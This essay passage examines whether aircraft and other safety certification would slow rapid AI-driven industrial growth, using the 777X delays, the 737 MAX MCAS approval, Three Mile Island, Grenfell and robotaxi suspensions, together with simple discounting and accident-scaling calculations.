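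GE Aerospace then redesigned a seal in the engine after finding that it wore out too soon, and the new part needs its own FAA approval. GE told investors that the old seal was good enough for the current tests and that the problem wouldn't delay the aircraft's entry into service, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X entry*. Boeing's chief executive, however, said that the engine approval might push some tests into 2027, but that Boeing still planned to deliver the first aircraft that year, seven years late, according to *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026). By November, Emirates expected its first 777Xs only towards the end of 2027, according to *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*.

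Boeing took a $4.9 billion charge when it moved the first 777-9 delivery to 2027, according to Broderick's *Boeing Confirms No 777-9 Deliveries Until At Least 2027*. The delay also means that customers have to keep flying older aircraft. Lufthansa, for example, is keeping some four-engine A340s as a precaution, according to ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27*.

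It's hard to say how much of the 777X's delay is due to certification. Boeing would have had to fix a weak seal under any rules, and in 2024 it paused flights after finding cracks in parts that hold the engine to the wing. But the FAA also became stricter after the 737 MAX crashes, and in 2021 it told Boeing that the 777X wasn't ready for certification flights. The 777X is therefore decent evidence that a derivative can lose its time advantage when it changes as much as a new design would, but weaker evidence about modest updates.

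### A small improvement soon or a large one later

Suppose a manufacturer can cut a machine's running costs by 5% with approval in two years, or by 30% with approval in nine. If the owners spend $1 billion a year running the machines, the first option saves them $50 million a year from year two, and the second saves them $300 million a year from year nine. If the savings last forever, their present value is S × e^(−rt) / r, where S is the yearly saving, t is the wait in years and r is the continuous discount rate.

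| Discount rate | 5% improvement in two years | 30% improvement in nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $905 million | $3,826 million |
| 10% | $409 million | $1,220 million |
| 30% | $91 million | $67 million |
| 69% | $18 million | $0.9 million |

The two options are worth the same when e^(7r) = 6, which gives a discount rate of about 26%. A company that can borrow at 10% should wait for the large improvement. In an economy that doubles every year, investment in new factories might earn around 69%, and the small improvement would be worth about 20 times as much as the large one.

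But the table assumes a constant number of machines. If that number also doubled every year, the savings would double too and cancel the discounting, so the 30% improvement would look better again.

The result is similar for machines that make more machines. Suppose the small improvement raises an economy's growth rate by 5% from year two, and the large one raises it by 30% from year nine. The economy with the large improvement catches up after 10.4 years, whatever the original growth rate. If both economies were originally doubling every year, the one with the small improvement would be 27% larger than the other by year nine. A country worried about a rival might not accept falling that far behind, even temporarily.

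The example so far gives the manufacturer only one chance to improve the existing machine. If it could instead make a 5% improvement every two years, the four improvements by year eight would compound to 22%, and the new design would still be better when it arrived. If each improvement were 7%, the total would be 31%, and the new design would be slightly worse than the improved machine when it entered service.

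Faster technical progress makes this problem much worse, because at approval the new design's technology is seven years older than the derivative's. If technology improves at a continuous rate i, the new design's basic layout has to make it e^(7i) times as good to match the derivative. That means 7% better if technology improves at 1% a year, but more than eight times as good at 30% a year, which would be hard for any layout to achieve.

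This calculation underrates new designs because it assumes that the manufacturer can't change anything during the review. In practice, the manufacturer can make changes, though it may have to repeat tests. An approved new design can also have derivatives of its own. Two years after the new design arrived, a derivative could combine its better layout with recent technology and permanently overtake the old design. But that would be 11 years after the first application, and an economy that doubled every year would by then be about 2,000 times larger.

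### How far old designs can go

The fuel efficiency of airliners is the best evidence that small improvements can add up. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimates that the average fuel burn of new airliners fell by 41% between 1970 and 2019, or about 1% a year. Most of these aircraft have the same layout as the Boeing 707 of the 1950s, with a tube-shaped body, swept wings and engines hung under the wings. Some of the savings came with new types such as the 787 rather than with derivatives of earlier designs.

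Derivatives can also contain quite radical parts. Engines have their own type certificates, so an old aircraft design can have a new kind of engine. One of the A320neo's two engine options has a gearbox between the fan and the turbine, which no airliner of that size had used before.

But a saving of 41% in 49 years is slow compared with an industrial explosion. Even if AI found another 15% for every derivative and the FAA approved one every four years, performance would take 20 years to double. The number of aircraft could still grow much faster than that, because manufacturers could keep copying approved designs. Certification would instead limit the acceleration that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better technology, at least in products that need public approval.

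A radical design would have to take the slow route. The American company JetZero is developing an airliner whose body and wings form a single lifting surface, and says the design could halve fuel use. It would need a new type certificate, and the FAA would probably have to write special conditions for things like evacuating a very wide cabin. Some of the preference for old layouts would remain even if approval were instant, because airports have built their gates for ordinary airliners, manufacturers have tooled their factories to make tube-shaped fuselages, and airlines like aircraft that their pilots already know how to fly.

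Rockets give some idea of how quickly engineers can redesign a vehicle when no authority has to certify the design. SpaceX first launched its Starship rocket in April 2023 and launched a substantially redesigned version 21 months later. Several of the rockets exploded, which was tolerable because nobody was aboard. Similar losses would end most airliner programmes.

AI could make derivatives better by searching for the largest improvement that the FAA wouldn't classify as significant. This would be useful, but some of the effort would go towards satisfying the rule instead of finding the best aircraft. A company with very capable AI designers might prefer to use them on factory robots or solar panels, where it could start selling a completely new design within months.

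## Accidents and the rules that followed

Bypassing certification could eventually slow growth if it caused accidents that led to stricter rules. Something like this happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, a derivative of an earlier model that the FAA approved after leaving most of the detailed checking to Boeing. But accidents don't always hold an industry back. Car crashes killed tens of thousands of Americans a year for decades before Congress set federal car safety standards, and China's high-speed railways kept expanding after a deadly collision in 2011.

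### The 737 MAX's flight-control software

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which affects how the aircraft pitches up and down. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that the aircraft had two such sensors but MCAS relied on only one. If the pilots pulled the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later, and this repeated for as long as the sensor gave a high reading.

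On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The same fault had appeared on the same aircraft the day before, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told that crew how to cut the power MCAS was using to move the tail. The captain didn't mention this in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know. On 10 March 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in much the same way, killing 157 people, for a total of 346 deaths in the two crashes.

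The FAA knew little about MCAS, partly because it had authorised Boeing employees to check compliance on its behalf. The Department of Transportation's inspector general compiled a timeline of the approval (OIG, 2020). In late 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. It had delegated 79 of 91 three years later, and all 91 by March 2017, when it approved the aircraft.

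In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful so that it would also work at low speeds. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment did not, and he recommended handing oversight of it to Boeing. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA agreed, still thinking of the weaker version.

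The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The rules didn't require Boeing to share the result. In a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

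The Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the MAX, and that this process left the FAA with a serious misunderstanding of the software. The MAX is therefore only partly a case of bypassing certification. This makes it more relevant to rapid AI-driven industrial growth, because a regulator with far more applications than reviewers would be tempted to delegate in the same way.

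### The grounding and the 2020 law

After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the fleet on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and lifted the order in November 2020. By then Boeing had rewritten the software, and airlines had to reroute some wiring and retrain their pilots. An economy that doubled every year would more than triple in those 20 months. Boeing put its direct costs at around $20 billion. Nobody knows how long a full review of MCAS would have taken in 2016, but probably much less than 20 months, so Boeing seems to have lost time as well as money by playing the software down.

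In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems or risk civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA can't reward its staff for meeting certification deadlines. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explains in *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) that the FAA also can't delegate the approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react.

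The act, which made certification slower, also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed it up, in part by delegating as much as it could. The 2018 law had been enacted a little over two years before the act and 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

The crashes also affected the certification of later versions of the MAX. For the 737-7, the FAA (2026) did or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, safety assessments and cockpit alerts. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) attributes the delay to technical problems as well as closer scrutiny. One problem was an engine anti-ice system that could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure, so some of the extra years went into fixing a real hazard.

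Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the 737-10 was the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. Its approval set deadlines for the rest of the family. New 737s must have better protection against false sensor readings from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

Congress and the FAA have since relaxed some of the restrictions. The 2020 law would have barred approval of new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. When Boeing missed that deadline, Congress lifted it for the MAX in return for the changes Ryan describes. Yamat and Funk (2025) reported in *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* that the FAA also raised the cap it had imposed on MAX production after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines aircraft.

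In July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX and 787. The agency had taken that power away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Before returning it, the FAA had taken turns with Boeing issuing the certificates, switching each week, and found similar production quality in both sets of weeks.

The MAX is mixed evidence for a regulatory ratchet. The main law has survived, but Boeing regained some of its powers within seven years. The inspector general recommended updating the changed-product rule to deal with new technology in old designs, and still lists that recommendation as open.

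### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began when the pumps that fed water to one reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but a valve that had opened to relieve pressure stuck open. The operators believed it had closed, but the control-room light they relied on showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Because of misleading readings from other instruments, the operators thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no effect on the health of people nearby.

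A similar valve had stuck open at a reactor in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but nobody passed the warning on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

The NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year. It then required operating and unfinished plants to install better instruments, review their control rooms, put a technical adviser on every shift, improve training and prepare emergency plans for the area within ten miles. The undamaged reactor at the same site stayed shut until October 1985.

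In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) compared American reactors finished before and after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The later ones typically cost 2.8 times as much, excluding interest, and took 2.2 times as long to build. This comparison exaggerates the accident's effect, because a project already running late in 1979 falls into the later group whatever caused its delay.

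Costs, including those Komanoff measured, were also rising well before the accident. Among the reactors finished by 1979, those started in 1972 cost nearly three times as much as those started in 1967. The new requirements probably made an existing problem worse, especially for half-built plants whose builders had to redo finished work.

Some of the requirements may have raised output enough to cover their cost. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and about 90% from the early 2000s, partly because operators had better training and maintenance. The requirements are still good evidence for a ratchet, because most of them stayed in force for decades and it took a presidential order in 2025 to start a broad loosening of reactor rules.

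### A tower fire and two robotaxi companies

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. It started in a fridge-freezer and spread up the outside of the building through plastic-filled panels that contractors had recently added. A public inquiry found that manufacturers had misled customers about fire tests and that the government's drive to cut regulation had led officials to neglect fire safety. A fire in another London block had killed six people in 2009, and a coroner had asked for clearer guidance in 2013. The government hadn't finished revising the guidance when Grenfell burned.

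Parliament passed a new building safety law in 2022, and the approvals that cause long waits for tall buildings in England began in October 2023. Deregulation ended in stricter rules, but more than six years after the fire. An economy that doubled every year would grow about eightyfold in that time, so rules made at this pace might take effect after most of the expansion they were meant to control.

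Regulators can act much faster against a single company. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The state didn't suspend Cruise's competitor Waymo, and in March 2024 it allowed Waymo to expand.

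On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways, although nobody had been hurt. Three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until the company fixes the problem.

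Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported that month, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. The department may still be right, because most of those miles were on city streets and a car that enters a freeway work zone at speed could kill several people. But crashes in American work zones, nearly all involving human drivers, already kill around 900 people a year, and no state bars human drivers as a group from freeways. The case supports the premise that the public, or at least its regulators, accepts less risk from a new machine than from a familiar one.

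### Industries that kept growing

In 1921, about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By 1966 the rate had fallen to 5.5, but Americans were driving about 17 times as far, so yearly deaths had risen from about 13,000 to 51,000. Congress did not require federal safety standards for cars until that year, and driving kept growing afterwards.

In July 2011, one high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou, China, after lightning damaged badly designed signalling equipment, and 40 people died. An official inquiry criticised the railway ministry for reviewing the equipment too loosely. The government suspended new projects and cut the top speed from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour, but it allowed 350 again from 2017. The high-speed network grew from about 6,600 kilometres at the end of 2011 to 48,000 at the end of 2024.

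Early aviation grew after its rules became stricter. Manufacturers had asked for federal regulation because they thought the public wouldn't trust flying without it. Congress passed a law in 1926 that introduced licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and more than 170,000 in 1929, although fatal crashes were still common.

| Accident or incident | Deaths | Immediate halt | Later outcome |
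|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None known | New licences for almost a year, the neighbouring reactor for over six | Stricter rules for decades |
| Wenzhou trains, 2011 | 40 | New projects | Speeds restored from 2017, network seven times larger by 2024 |
| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | 72 | None across the industry | New approvals from 2023 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 | Whole fleet for 20 months | Stricter law, some powers later returned |
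| Cruise, 2023 | None | Cruise's driverless cars | Cruise closed its robotaxi service, Waymo expanded |
| Waymo, 2026 | None | Freeway driving | Not yet known |

The number of deaths doesn't explain these differences. The Three Mile Island accident caused no known deaths, while in 1966 cars killed more people in the United States every three days than the two 737 MAX crashes did in total. Car crashes usually kill one or two people at a time, and the police can often blame a driver, whereas a failure caused by a machine's design raises doubts about every machine built the same way.

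It also matters whether people can do without the technology. Utilities could burn coal instead of building reactors, and airlines could fly older aircraft instead of the MAX. Americans had few substitutes for cars. The Chinese government badly wanted its railways, and the same ministry ran and regulated them. If an economy depended on robots, giving them up would be as hard as giving up driving would have been for Americans.

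A particular robot model would be easier to give up, provided that factories had others. Regulators might suspend one design for a year or two while the rest of the industry grew, much as California stopped Cruise and let Waymo expand. The quickest way to grow without new certificates is for all manufacturers to copy one very good design, but this increases the risk, because a serious fault in that design could stop most of the production loop at once.

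### When the number of machines doubles every year

Even a safe type of machine causes many accidents if there are enough copies. If the number of machines doubles every year and the accident rate per machine stays constant, there will be 1,024 times as many accidents a year after ten years. To keep the yearly count steady, the rate would have to halve every year.

| Yearly fall in accidents per machine | Accidents a year after ten years, compared with the start |
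|---|---|
| None | 1,024 times as many |
| 7% | about 500 times |
| 30% | about 29 times |
| 50% | the same number |

Airlines roughly match the second row of the table. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) found in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight has fallen by about 7% a year since the late 1960s, or by half every decade. An industry that doubled every year would need to improve about ten times as fast.

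That comparison may be too pessimistic, because a fast-growing industry also gains experience faster. On American roads between 1921 and 1966, deaths per mile fell by about 30% each time yearly mileage doubled. If robots improved by that much with each doubling, they would reach the third row. But better roads and medical care also reduced deaths, and these took decades regardless of how many cars there were.

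Rare disasters are harder to prepare for than frequent small accidents. An industry with 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, would wait about a century on average for its first one. If the number of reactors instead doubled every year, the industry would have about a 70% chance of at least one serious accident within seven years, and could expect about ten in the eleventh year.

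Rapid growth also hides faults that take time to develop. In a fleet that doubles every year, only one machine in eight is more than three years old. If a part starts to fail after three years, there will be seven younger machines with the same part for every one old enough to have the problem. The MAX fleet was small by comparison, with fewer than 400 aircraft in service when regulators grounded it. Even so, an FAA analysis after the first crash estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

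But more machines don't always put more people in danger. A robot that breaks down in a factory with nobody inside costs its owner money and probably never makes the news. The accidents most likely to bring new rules would involve trucks, reactors, chemical plants and large batteries, because these can hurt people outside the factory. Robot factories could therefore have far more breakdowns than today's factories and still attract little regulation.

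### Whether better testing could keep up

People who expect growth to continue can reply that AI would make machines much safer. Manufacturers could simulate millions of rare situations before selling a product, and could send a software fix to every robot overnight. If accident rates halved every year, bypassing certification might cause no backlash.

It would be difficult to prove before release that robots cause fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million hours. If accidents are independent, a fleet would have to run for about 300 million hours without a fatal one to establish this with 95% confidence. A hundred prototypes running day and night would need more than 340 years. A million robots would need less than two weeks, but they would already be in use. Simulation would have to make up almost all of the missing test time.

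Developers could provide good evidence for simulation by publishing their predictions before release. An outside body with access to the accident data could then check whether the predicted rates were right and what share of the serious failures had already appeared in simulation. If that share rose with each new model, and the real accident rate fell at least as fast as the number of machines grew, regulators would have a good reason to accept simulation in place of long trials. A low average accident rate wouldn't be enough, because it could hide a fault that all the machines shared.

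Waymo has driven its cars for billions of miles in simulation, and their low injury rate suggests that simulation works well for ordinary traffic. But the cars kept entering construction zones even after the company had tried to correct the problem.

A simulator can find a fault without preventing the accident. In 2012, six years before the first MAX crash, Boeing's simulator revealed the danger of a slow response to MCAS, but the result never reached the FAA's engineers. A regulator that relied on simulation would need to see the failed runs as well as the successful ones and still need the power to delay the product.
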